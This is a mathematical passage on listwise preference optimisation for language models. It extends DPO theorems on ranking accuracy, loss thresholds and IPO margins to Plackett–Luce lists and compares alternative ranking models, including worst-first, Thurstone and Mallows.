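Number the outputs from best to worst, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to $y_i$. For $i$ ranked above $j$, the reference log-ratio is $c_{ij} = \log(q_j/q_i)$, and $c_k$ is short for the log-ratio of the neighbours $y_k$ and $y_{k+1}$. The definition of the implicit reward gives

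$$g_i - g_j = \beta\left(\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} + c_{ij}\right),$$

so the policy favours $y_i$ over $y_j$ exactly when the gap $g_i - g_j$ exceeds $\beta c_{ij}$. It gets the whole order right when each of the $n-1$ neighbouring gaps exceeds its own $\beta c_k$.

### The ideal policy

Suppose the share of raters who prefer $y_w$, written $\alpha$, equals the true Bradley–Terry probability. Chen and colleagues prove that perfect optimisation of either DPO or RLHF then produces a policy with

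$$\frac{p_w}{p_l} = \frac{q_w}{q_l}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If three quarters of raters prefer the winner and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The ideal policy would therefore favour the winner even if the reference model made the loser 1,000 times as probable.

The formula holds unchanged for every pair in a list. The ideal policy multiplies each $q_i$ by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and rescales, so for any two outputs

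$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{q_i}{q_j}\, e^{(r_i - r_j)/\beta}.$$

Under Plackett–Luce, the probability $\alpha_{ij}$ that $y_i$ ranks above $y_j$ depends only on their two strengths, so $e^{r_i - r_j} = \alpha_{ij}/(1-\alpha_{ij})$. Substituting this gives the pair formula again. With unlimited rankings, the list loss is lowest when the model's ranking probabilities match the true ones. This fixes every difference $r_i - r_j$, so the list loss leads to the same policy. Training on all pairs also has this optimum, but training only on adjacent pairs does not.

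Plackett–Luce restricts which pairwise preference shares can occur together. If 75% of raters put A above B and 75% put B above C, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so under the model 90% must put A above C. If only 75% do, no set of rewards fits all three pairs.

The result also holds only if the policy can represent the ideal distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first output more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. DPO raises $\theta$ when most of the data compare the first output with the third, even if the preferences contain no errors.

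Full rankings would prevent that failure. Every ranking of the three outputs contains each pair once, so no pair can dominate. The second output tends to rank highest, so at $\theta = 0$ a gradient descent step on the average Plackett–Luce loss lowers $\theta$. The loss is convex in $\theta$ here, so its minimum also lies below zero, where the second output is the most likely and the average reward is above its starting value. But the policy still can't learn the correct order, because any negative $\theta$ puts the first output last when it should come second.

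### Idealised accuracy and the limit on β

The formula shows when even a perfectly trained policy would rank a pair wrongly. Taking logarithms, the ideal policy gets the pair right if

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > \beta c.$$

Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that meet this condition the idealised ranking accuracy. Computing it requires the individual votes, so they used the Alpaca Farm validation set, which has four raters per pair. A unanimous vote would give infinite log-odds, so they replaced $\alpha = 1$ with 0.999, which gives log-odds of 6.9. A three-to-one vote gives log-odds of 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a unanimous pair can overcome a reference log-ratio of up to 69, and a three-to-one pair can overcome one of up to 11. With $\beta = 10$, these limits fall to 0.69 and 0.11.

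For Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the median idealised accuracy over five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10 was 97 to 99%, and the minimum was 86 to 91%. Gemma 7B IT had lower figures, with a minimum of 67% for plain probabilities. The four models' actual accuracies were 19 to 59 points below the medians. Most of this shortfall therefore arises because training stops far from the ideal policy, and only a small part of the low scores is due to the reference model's influence on that policy.

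For exact match on a list, the condition must hold for every pair of neighbours:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{k,k+1}}{1-\alpha_{k,k+1}} > \beta c_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

The pair with the smallest ratio of preference log-odds to reference log-ratio sets the upper limit on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model ranks three neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, each with a log-ratio of 10. If 75% of raters' choices favour the better output in two of the pairs, those pairs require $\beta$ to be below 0.11. If the third pair is nearly a tie, with 55% favouring the better output, $\beta$ must be below 0.02.

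Longer lists are more likely to contain such a pair. If nine outputs cover the same range of quality as four, they lie closer together, so the log-odds between neighbours are smaller. A longer list also has more neighbouring pairs, and each must meet its condition. If each neighbouring pair in lists of four met its condition 90% of the time, independently of the others, the ideal policy would get 73% of the lists right.

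UltraFeedback has only one GPT-4 verdict per list, so its idealised exact-match accuracy is unknown. Treating that verdict as certain would make the log-odds infinite and give the ideal policy perfect accuracy at any $\beta$. Chen and colleagues warn against doing this for pairs, since one person's verdict doesn't show that everyone would agree.

Haldar and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for *f*-RPO, whose optimal implicit rewards never reverse the true order. The policy's probabilities also follow the true order if

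$$\beta \le \inf_{x,\,k:\; c_k > 0} \frac{\Delta_k}{c_k},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the optimal implicit rewards of $y_k$ and $y_{k+1}$, and the infimum covers every prompt. The theorem requires the right-hand side to be positive. If the reference model already has every neighbouring pair in order, any $\beta$ works.

For list DPO under Plackett–Luce, $\Delta_k$ is the log-odds that raters prefer $y_k$ to $y_{k+1}$, and the bound matches the condition for the ideal policy. In *f*-RPO, $\Delta_k$ depends instead on how the two outputs rank among all those that might be sampled for the prompt. For example, with lists of four, reverse KL and the rank weights that Haldar and colleagues use, an output better than 80% of possible outputs has an optimal implicit reward 1.19 higher than one better than 60% of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in their experiments, the policy orders these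 two correctly as long as the reference log-ratio is at most 11.9.

The theorem is much less useful for total variation, their other recommended divergence. Its optimal implicit reward only sorts outputs into two groups, so in a ranking of three or more outputs, at least one neighbouring pair has no reward gap. If the reference model ranks that pair in the wrong order, the bound is zero and no positive $\beta$ satisfies it. The total variation loss still did well in their experiments, so its success must come from the course of training rather than from its optimum.

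### The sanity check

Chen and colleagues include a result confirming that DPO works under easy conditions. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the trained policy also ranks it correctly. The loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so a loss of 0.6 or less means that training has increased the preferred output's implicit reward relative to the other's. This change preserves the reference model's correct order.

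The same threshold works for lists of any length. Each term of the Plackett–Luce loss satisfies

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j>k} e^{g_j - g_k}\Big) \ge \log\big(1 + e^{g_{k+1} - g_k}\big).$$

All the terms are positive, so if their total is at most 0.6, each term is also at most 0.6. This requires $g_k > g_{k+1}$ for every $k$. Therefore, if the reference model ranked the whole list in the correct order, the policy does too.

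The threshold stays the same, but the starting loss is $\log n!$, so training has much further to go. If all neighbouring gaps are equal, a loss of 0.6 requires the following:

| Outputs | Starting loss | Gap between neighbours at a loss of 0.6 | Required change in the neighbours' probability ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 7 times |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.19 | 147,000 times |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.64 | 13 million times |
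| 9 | 12.80 | 2.62 | about 240 billion times |

A modest improvement on the starting probability is enough for a pair, but for a list of four, the Plackett–Luce probability of the observed ranking has to rise from 1 in 24 (about 4%) to 55%.

The other condition also becomes harder to meet, because the reference model must rank the entire list correctly. On UltraFeedback, the models tested by raw probability ranked fewer than 2% of lists correctly. Chen and colleagues already call the pairwise version "somewhat moot" for a similar reason.

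They also note that Markov's inequality extends their results on single pairs to a dataset. If the reference model orders every example correctly and the average loss is $\bar{\mathcal L}$, a share of at least $1 - \bar{\mathcal L}/0.693$ of the examples must remain in order. For both pairs and lists, an average loss of 0.3 means that at least 57% remain in order. The bound gives no guarantee once the average loss is 0.693 or more, even though 0.693 would be a large improvement on the initial loss of 3.18 for lists of four.

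### The loss threshold becomes two bounds

The main theorem about DPO in the paper by Chen and colleagues removes the assumption of a correct reference model. For a pair with reference log-ratio $c$, the policy has the right order if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The proof is that the order is right when the gap $g_w - g_l$ is at least $\beta c$, and the loss decreases as that gap grows.

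The threshold can be extremely low. The HH-RLHF pair about VPN services has a reference log-ratio of 457.6, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy favoured the better output. The pair would look learned on a training curve long before then.

For a list, the equivalence splits into two separate statements. The first is a guarantee. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest reference log-ratio among neighbours. If

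$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c_{\max}),$$

the whole order is right. As in the sanity check, no term can exceed the total, so every neighbouring gap is at least $\beta c_{\max}$, which is enough for each pair.

In the other direction, suppose the order is right. Then $g_i - g_j \ge \beta c_{ij}$ for every pair, and putting these inequalities into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j>i} e^{-\beta c_{ij}}\Big).$$

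A loss above this bound therefore proves that the order is wrong. The bound equals the loss of a policy that gives all the listed outputs the same probability.

With two outputs, the bounds coincide and reduce to the original theorem. With more, a loss between the bounds does not determine the order. If the reference model gives all the outputs equal probability, this range runs from 0.69 to 1.79 for three outputs, from 0.69 to 3.18 for four and from 0.69 to 12.80 for nine. Training on a correctly labelled list of four therefore starts at the top of the range and may never leave it.

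Here are two invented policies for a list of four, with an indifferent reference model, so that the order by implicit reward is also the order by probability:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Order right? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | yes | 1.94 |
| Policy 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | no | 1.45 |

The second policy has the lower loss even though it swaps the last two outputs, because its wide gaps at the top reduce the loss by more than the swap increases it. This can't happen with a single pair, where, for a given reference log-ratio, a lower loss always means a wider gap in the right direction.

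Neither bound can be improved using the total loss alone. A policy can have one neighbouring pair barely wrong and all the other outputs so far apart that their terms almost vanish, which brings the loss arbitrarily close to the lower bound. One difficult pair therefore sets the loss threshold that guarantees the order of the whole list. If a list of four has neighbouring log-ratios of −20, 50 and −10, and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.0067 to guarantee the order, the same as for a single pair with a log-ratio of 50.

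Splitting the ranking into all its pairs doesn't avoid the problem. With an indifferent reference model and four outputs, a summed all-pairs loss between 0.69 and 4.16 doesn't show whether the model orders the outputs correctly. If the loss is averaged over the six pairs, these bounds become 0.12 and 0.69. Some neighbours may therefore still be in the wrong order at an average of 0.4, even though the loss has fallen well below its starting value of 0.69.

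An exact test of the order takes little extra compute, because the training code already computes all the log-probabilities the test needs. The code can compare each gap between neighbouring outputs with its own $\beta c_k$ and record how many pass. This count is more informative than the loss about whether training is correcting the order.

### Fixed margins in IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. Write $h_i = \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. The loss on a pair is

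$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \big(h_w - h_l - m\big)^2, \qquad m = \frac{1}{2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ plays the role that $\beta$ has in DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while the IPO loss reaches zero at a gap of $m$ and rises again beyond it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this keeps the policy's log-ratios close to those of the reference model, which the minimum of the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not.

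The fixed target also limits which mistakes IPO can correct. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference log-ratio $c$ is greater than the margin $m$, a policy with zero loss has the pair in the wrong order. If $c$ is at most $m$, a loss of at most $(m-c)^2$ guarantees the right order. With $\tau = 0.1$, the margin is 5, so training to zero loss corrects a pair only if the reference model makes the worse output at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the better one.

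Even for pairs, the guarantee holds in only one direction, because a policy whose gap is far above $m$ has the right order but a large loss.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, however clear or doubtful the preference. In a list, these targets contradict each other. If A leads B by $m$ and B leads C by $m$, then A leads C by $2m$, but the loss sets that target at $m$ too, so no policy can reach zero loss on all three pairs.

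The best compromise for three outputs follows from simple calculus. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two neighbouring gaps, and minimise

$$(a-m)^2 + (b-m)^2 + (a+b-m)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a = b = 2m/3$, with a loss of $m^2/3$. For $n$ outputs, the same least-squares calculation gives

$$h_i = \frac{n+1-2i}{n}\,m,$$

up to a constant that is the same for all the outputs. Neighbours are then $2m/n$ apart, and the lowest possible loss is $m^2(n-1)(n-2)/6$:

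| Outputs | Gap between neighbours | Gap from best to worst | Lowest summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $m$ | $m$ | 0 |
| 3 | $0.67m$ | $1.33m$ | $0.33m^2$ |
| 4 | $0.50m$ | $1.50m$ | $m^2$ |
| 9 | $0.22m$ | $1.78m$ | $9.33m^2$ |

At this minimum, the policy ranks the whole list correctly only if every neighbouring log-ratio $c_k$ is below $2m/n$. With $m = 5$, IPO can correct a reference log-ratio of up to 5 for a pair, but only up to 2.5 between neighbours in a list of four and 1.1 in a list of nine. Moving from pairs to lists without changing $\tau$ therefore makes wrongly ordered neighbours harder to correct.

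The guarantee for pairs has a list version too. If $c_{\max}$ is at most $2m/n$, the order is right whenever

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} \le \frac{m^2(n-1)(n-2)}{6} + \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{2m}{n} - c_{\max}\right)^2,$$

with the loss summed over all pairs. The first term is the unavoidable loss, and the second is the largest excess that cannot flip a pair of neighbours. For $n = 2$, the formula reduces to $(m-c)^2$. With four outputs and an indifferent reference model, the loss starts at $6m^2$ and guarantees the order once it is down to $1.5m^2$.

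The remaining loss follows from IPO's own derivation. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), IPO's reward for an output is its average probability of beating an output of the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the gap $h_i - h_j$ in the ideal policy as $1/\tau$ times the difference between the rewards of outputs $i$ and $j$. These ideal gaps add up consistently along a list.

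The compromise for a list has exactly this form if the opponents come from the list itself. The output in place $i$ beats $n-i$ of the $n$ outputs and ties with itself, so its average win rate is $(n-i+\tfrac12)/n$. Neighbours' win rates differ by $1/n$, and multiplying by $1/\tau = 2m$ gives a gap of $2m/n$. Each label records only which output won, so a fit to win rates can't match every label exactly. Training on lists of four has therefore reached the optimum when the loss stops at $m^2$.

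Developers who want larger gaps can train only on adjacent pairs. Every neighbouring gap can then equal $m$, so the loss can reach zero. Comparing the best output with each of the others also allows zero loss, but it gives the others the same $h$, so the policy keeps them in the reference model's order.

The margin can also grow with the distance in rank. A target of $m(j-i)$ for outputs $i$ and $j$ is consistent across the whole list, because gaps of $m$ between neighbours satisfy every pair. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, use margins of this kind in their method, DRPO. Their loss is a smoothed NDCG, and their score is the length-normalised log-probability with no reference model. They add a fixed amount to the score for each place down the ranking, so a better output has to lead by that amount per place. A running average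 of past scores at each rank adjusts the margins during training.

Replacing this score with the ordinary implicit reward lowered the GPT-4-judged win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model from 42.8% to 38.3%, with reported uncertainties of 3 to 5 points. The change also brought back the reference model and removed the length normalisation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the margins.

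Chen and colleagues suggest another remedy for pairs, a margin that depends on each pair's reference log-ratio. In the limiting case, where the target is $m + c$, a model with zero loss would rank every pair correctly. But $h_w - h_l - c$ equals $\log(p_w/p_l)$, so the loss would no longer depend on the reference model and would lose the restraint that IPO was meant to provide.

### How often training corrects a wrong order

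The theorems show what would follow from a given loss, but not which losses training reaches. To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF data, using three random seeds for each model. They sorted 1,000 random training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly.

In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but few pairs changed order. By the point of lowest validation loss, where developers would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider gaps on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

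These were training pairs, so failure to generalise can't be the reason. The loss threshold may explain the result. Pairs with a large positive reference log-ratio flip only once their loss is tiny, and the reference model had already ranked correctly most of the pairs that the trained models got right. The hardest pairs to learn also had much longer texts. The 10% figure may not hold for DPO in general, because all the runs used one dataset and models from 2023 or earlier, and stopping early keeps any policy near its reference model.

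A later pairwise method, *FocalPO* (2025), shifts DPO training toward pairs that the model already ranks correctly instead of trying to correct more pairs. It changes the weights in DPO's gradient so that they peak where the two implicit rewards are nearly equal and fall off on both sides, which reduces the influence of pairs whose implicit rewards strongly contradict the labels.

No published study appears to have repeated the flipping count for lists. The closest evidence comes from Haldar and colleagues, who report accuracy on 369 held-out lists of five before and after training. The net correction in this table is the gain in pair accuracy divided by the share of pairs that were wrong at the start:

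| Model and loss | Pairs correct | Net correction of wrong pairs | Whole lists correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 48.6% | | 1.4% |
| Plackett–Luce | 52.2% | 7% | 2.4% |
| *f*-RPO, reverse KL | 56.6% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 67.9% | | 3.0% |
| Plackett–Luce | 68.5% | 2% | 4.4% |
| *f*-RPO, reverse KL | 69.8% | 6% | 5.1% |

The Plackett–Luce results resemble the pairwise finding, with net corrections below 10%. The 7-billion-parameter model ranked about five more whole lists correctly, out of 369. But a small net correction, such as 2%, could mean that training changed hardly any pairs, or that it fixed many and broke almost as many others. The comparison is also weaker because Haldar and colleagues scored outputs by length-normalised probability, which removes many of the extreme log-ratios, and because each run had only 1,675 training lists,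 or about 105 updates.

The Plackett–Luce gradient also gives a reason to expect lists to behave differently from pairs. At the start of training, it pushes the neighbours $y_k$ and $y_{k+1}$ in a list of $n$ outputs apart with a strength of $1/(n-k)$, the difference between their two derivatives. For a single pair, the strength is 1. In a list of four, it is 1/3 between the best two outputs, 1/2 between the middle two and 1 between the last two. In a list of nine, it is 1/8 between the best two. The summed all-pairs loss pushes every pair of neighbours apart with a strength of 1. If the outputs influenced each other equally through the network's shared parameters, early training with the Plackett–Luce loss would correct mistakes at the bottom of a list first. An experiment could test this by recording flips by position.

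Such an experiment would also need to count corrected pairs and corrected lists separately. A list with two wrong neighbouring pairs becomes correct only if both pairs flip and the other pairs keep their order. If each wrong pair had an independent 10% chance of flipping, at most 1% of such lists would end up in the correct order.

It is unclear how much a model's outputs would improve if training flipped more rankings. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the reference model's. For Pythia 2.8B, the two rose together early in DPO training. Once the weights had moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

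They then multiplied the reference log-ratio in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. A small $\gamma$ makes a pair easier to flip because it replaces $c$ with $\gamma c$ in the threshold, and in a list it would do the same for every neighbouring pair. Accuracy and win rate moved together only when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, which kept the policy closer to its reference model.

For lists, Zhou and colleagues found no such reversal. Across checkpoints from DRPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate correlated at 0.95 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 1.8-billion-parameter one. Their published significance levels imply about eight checkpoints per model. The same reward model ranked the training lists and judged the wins, so the two measures could rise together even if a different judge found no improvement.

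## Probability models of how a ranking arises

The list versions of the theorems and most of the losses are based on the Plackett–Luce model. Pairwise data cannot confirm this model, because two ranking procedures can differ in the probabilities they give to whole orders even when they give every pair the same probabilities.

### Best first or worst first

A Plackett–Luce rater picks the best output, then the best of the rest. A rater could instead remove the worst output, then the worst of those left, with the chance of removing each output proportional to the inverse of its strength. If outputs A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the inverses are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 7/4. The order A, C, B arises if the rater removes B first, with probability 2/7, and then C, with probability 4/5. The probability of this order is therefore 0.229, compared with 0.190 under Plackett–Luce.

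| Order | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

In both columns, the probabilities of the three orders that put A above B add up to 2/3. The columns also match on the other two pairs, so no number of pairwise comparisons could tell the procedures apart.

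Luce noticed the mismatch in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended it to an impossibility theorem a year later. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, gives a short proof. The theorem combines three assumptions that look harmless separately:

- The chance of choosing an item from a set equals the chance of ranking it first in that set.
- A ranking is a series of independent choices.
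- Working from best to worst or from worst to best gives the same preference order the same probability.

Together they imply that all the items are equally strong. The first two assumptions imply Luce's choice axiom in each direction, so there is one set of strengths for picking the best and another for picking the worst. Agreement on pairs makes the second set the inverse of the first. Equating the two probabilities of the order $i, j, k$ then leaves

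$$v_j^2 = v_i v_k,$$

so the middle item's strength must be the geometric mean of the other two. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this for A, B, C and for its reverse, which is why those two rows of the table match. Only equal strengths satisfy it for all six orders.

Yellott found by computer search that, for three items, the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.05, and considered this gap practically impossible to detect. That seems too pessimistic for datasets of today's size. If a rater picks the best first and the strengths are known to be 4, 2 and 1, the correct model's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.026 per ranking. About 175 rankings would bring the odds in its favour to 100 to 1. Having to estimate the strengths makes the test harder, but preference datasets contain tens of thousands of lists.

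In *Choosing to Rank*, Ragain and Ugander (2018) fitted best-first and worst-first models to 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi, and were surprised that the worst-first models fitted slightly better. They also mention that the dataset's documentation originally reversed the ranks, so anyone who used the data before the correction was fitting a different family of models than they intended.

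A worst-first version of list DPO is easy to write down, because $Z(x)$ cancels again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst first}} = \sum_{k=2}^{n} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j<k} e^{g_k - g_j}\Big).$$

The gradient of the worst-first loss is the mirror image of the Plackett–Luce gradient. For a list of four, the derivatives at the first step are −13/12 for the best output, −1/12 and +5/12 for the middle two, and +3/4 for the worst. The largest push now raises the best output instead of lowering the worst. In the earlier example, where the best and worst outputs have nearly parallel gradients, the Plackett–Luce loss made the best output less likely on the first step. The worst-first loss would make it more likely, since 13/12 − 3/4 is positive. The weakness also moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, where an output that a rater wrongly puts first in a list of $n$ can receive an upward push of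 almost $n-1$.

Held-out likelihood is the natural way to choose between the two losses. A simpler check is whether swaps are more common at the top of the list or at the bottom. If raters agree equally often about the top two outputs and the bottom two, best-first ranking produces more swaps at the top than at the bottom, and worst-first ranking does the reverse.

### Near-duplicates and independence from irrelevant alternatives

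Under Luce's axiom, also called independence from irrelevant alternatives, the odds of picking A over B don't depend on the rest of the list. The axiom fails when the list contains near-copies, which can easily happen when developers sample several outputs from one model.

Suppose raters like two different answers, A and B, equally well, and a third answer, A′, is A with a few words changed. A rater who judges content puts B first half the time and last the other half, with A and A′ next to each other in random order. Plackett–Luce with equal strengths puts B first only a third of the time, and puts it between A and A′ another third of the time, where this rater never puts it.

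Changing the strengths cannot repair the model. If B's strength is $b$ and each copy's is 1, the first choice calls for $b = 2$, because B wins it half the time. The second choice pulls $b$ towards zero, because once one copy has won, the other always beats B. Maximising the full likelihood gives

$$2b^2 + b - 2 = 0, \qquad b \approx 0.78.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would then multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by about 12, even though raters were evenly split. Training on the first choice alone would be worse, because B would be estimated to be twice as strong as A and the odds would shift by a factor of 1,024 in B's favour.

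The all-pairs loss depends only on how often each output beats each other one. A beats B in exactly half the rankings, so the loss correctly gives them equal fitted strengths. It does better than the full likelihood in this case, although it is less precise when Plackett–Luce holds.

Copies do no harm if every output has the same number of them. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) illustrates this with a choice among coffee, tea and milk. Replacing each drink with the same number of identical cups should leave the chance of choosing coffee unchanged, and under Luce's axiom it does. Copies are therefore a problem when one answer has more of them than another, and removing near-copies before training avoids this.

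Models that drop the axiom can fit human rankings much better. Ragain and Ugander tested one in which an item's score depends on the other items still available. On held-out sushi rankings, guessing had an average loss of 15.10, Plackett–Luce 14.24 and the new model 13.47, so the new model's improvement over guessing was nearly twice that of Plackett–Luce. Across their datasets, the gains came mostly from places below the first, so much of the difference would not have shown up in data on winners alone. But DPO's derivation requires a reward that depends only on the prompt and the output, so it can't directly use a score that changes with the rest of the list.

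### Random utility with other noise

Raters need not make successive choices at all. The UltraFeedback rankings, for example, come from scores. A random-utility model describes this more directly. Each output gets a utility, which is its reward plus noise, and the ranking sorts the utilities:

$$u_i = r(x,y_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \Pr(u_1 > u_2 > \dots > u_n).$$

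The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, using normally distributed noise. The DPO substitution still works, because adding $\beta \log Z(x)$ to every reward does not change the order of the utilities.

If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$, the result is exactly the Plackett–Luce model. Reversing the sign of the noise gives the worst-first model. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the right, and Yellott attributes the disagreement between the best-first and worst-first models to this asymmetry. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) studies both kinds of noise in experiments where people name the best and the worst option.

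Pairwise choice probabilities do not determine the noise distribution, because each choice depends only on the difference between two noise terms, and several distributions have the same distribution of differences. Yellott's 1977 paper proves that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces the probabilities given by Luce's axiom for both pairs and triples.

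With normal noise of standard deviation $s$, the pair probability is

$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its predictions for pairs are almost identical to those of Bradley–Terry. For rankings, it has the advantage that the direction of ranking makes no difference, as with any symmetric noise. The drawback is computational. The probability of a ranking of $n$ outputs is an integral over $n-1$ dimensions with no simple formula, so training would need simulation or an approximation.

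Correlated noise can also handle duplicates. If A and A′ share almost all their noise, their scores rise and fall together, and B comes first about half the time, as it should. The nested logit model, which Tang and Feng list among the random-utility models, correlates the noise by grouping similar items.

These assumptions about noise are unusually easy to check when the judge is a language model, because developers can have it score the same outputs many times and look at the spread. Symmetric scatter would favour normal noise, a long right tail would favour Gumbel noise, and scores that move together for similar outputs would favour correlated noise.

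### Mallows models

Mallows models, which date from 1957, start from an order instead of rewards. There is one central ranking $\mu_0$, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{\sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu',\mu_0)}}, \qquad 0 < \phi \le 1.$$

The dispersion $\phi$ sets how much rankings vary. When $\phi$ is near 0, almost every ranking equals the central one, and when it is 1, all rankings are equally likely. The distance $d$ is usually the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that a ranking and the central ranking order differently.

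This version can also be written as a series of choices. At each stage, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to $\phi$ raised to the number of remaining items that the central ranking puts above it. With $\phi = 1/2$ and the central order A, B, C, the first choice has odds of 4 : 2 : 1, as in the running example. But if B is chosen first, C becomes second among the remaining items and the odds of A over C fall from 4 : 1 to 2 : 1, which violates independence from irrelevant alternatives.

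The dispersion can depend on the prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, contrast "1 + 1 = ?", on which people agree, with a question about the best American city to live in. They apply the idea to pairs and treat an output's negative rank as its reward. If the distance is the sum of squared differences in place, as in Spearman's correlation, their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(-2 \log \phi(x)\,[g_w - g_l]\big).$$

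This is DPO with the implicit rewards scaled by a separate factor for each prompt. The factor is larger for prompts with a clear answer. Setting it to 1 for every prompt gives ordinary DPO.

For a whole list, maximum likelihood under the Kendall version of the Mallows model would minimise the number of wrongly ordered pairs, weighted by $-\log \phi(x)$. Fitting a Mallows model normally requires a computationally hard search for the central ranking. With a policy, this search is unnecessary because the policy's implicit rewards already order the outputs.

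Ragain and Ugander found that a Mallows model did worse than guessing on the sushi data, with a loss of 34.94. This is poor evidence against the model, because they used an approximate fitting method. A Mallows model with $\phi = 1$ is the uniform distribution, so a good fit could not do that badly. The model would be better supported if swaps occurred equally often at the top and bottom of lists, and if agreement about two outputs depended on how many places separate them instead of how much they differ in quality.

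### The RCPO framework and Mallows-RMJ

Tang and Feng combine reward-based and order-based models in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). RCPO replaces the rewards in a ranking model with implicit rewards and maximises the likelihood. The model's probabilities must depend on the prompt and the list only through the outputs' rewards, and its likelihood must be practical to optimise. DPO is a special case of RCPO that uses pairs and the Bradley–Terry model, and SimPO uses the same pairwise model with a different reward.

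Their main new loss comes from a Mallows model with an unusual distance, the reverse major index (RMJ). It compares only neighbours in the observed ranking and gives more weight to those near the top:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (n-i)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\mu_0 \text{ puts } y_{i+1} \text{ above } y_i\big].$$

Tang and Feng chose this distance because it gives simple formulas for partial lists as well as full ones. With $\phi = 1/2$ and the central order A, B, C, the two Mallows models compare with Plackett–Luce as follows:

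| | Plackett–Luce | Mallows, Kendall | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| A above B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B above C | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A above C | 0.800 | 0.762 | 0.667 |

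Under Mallows-RMJ, the better output wins any pair with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, however far apart the two are, because the model ignores the size of reward gaps and uses only the order of the outputs. If the correct order is A, B, C, then B, C, A is twice as likely as B, A, C, even though it puts the best output last. Each list has one wrongly ordered pair of neighbours, but the pair is lower in B, C, A, and the model penalises lower errors less.

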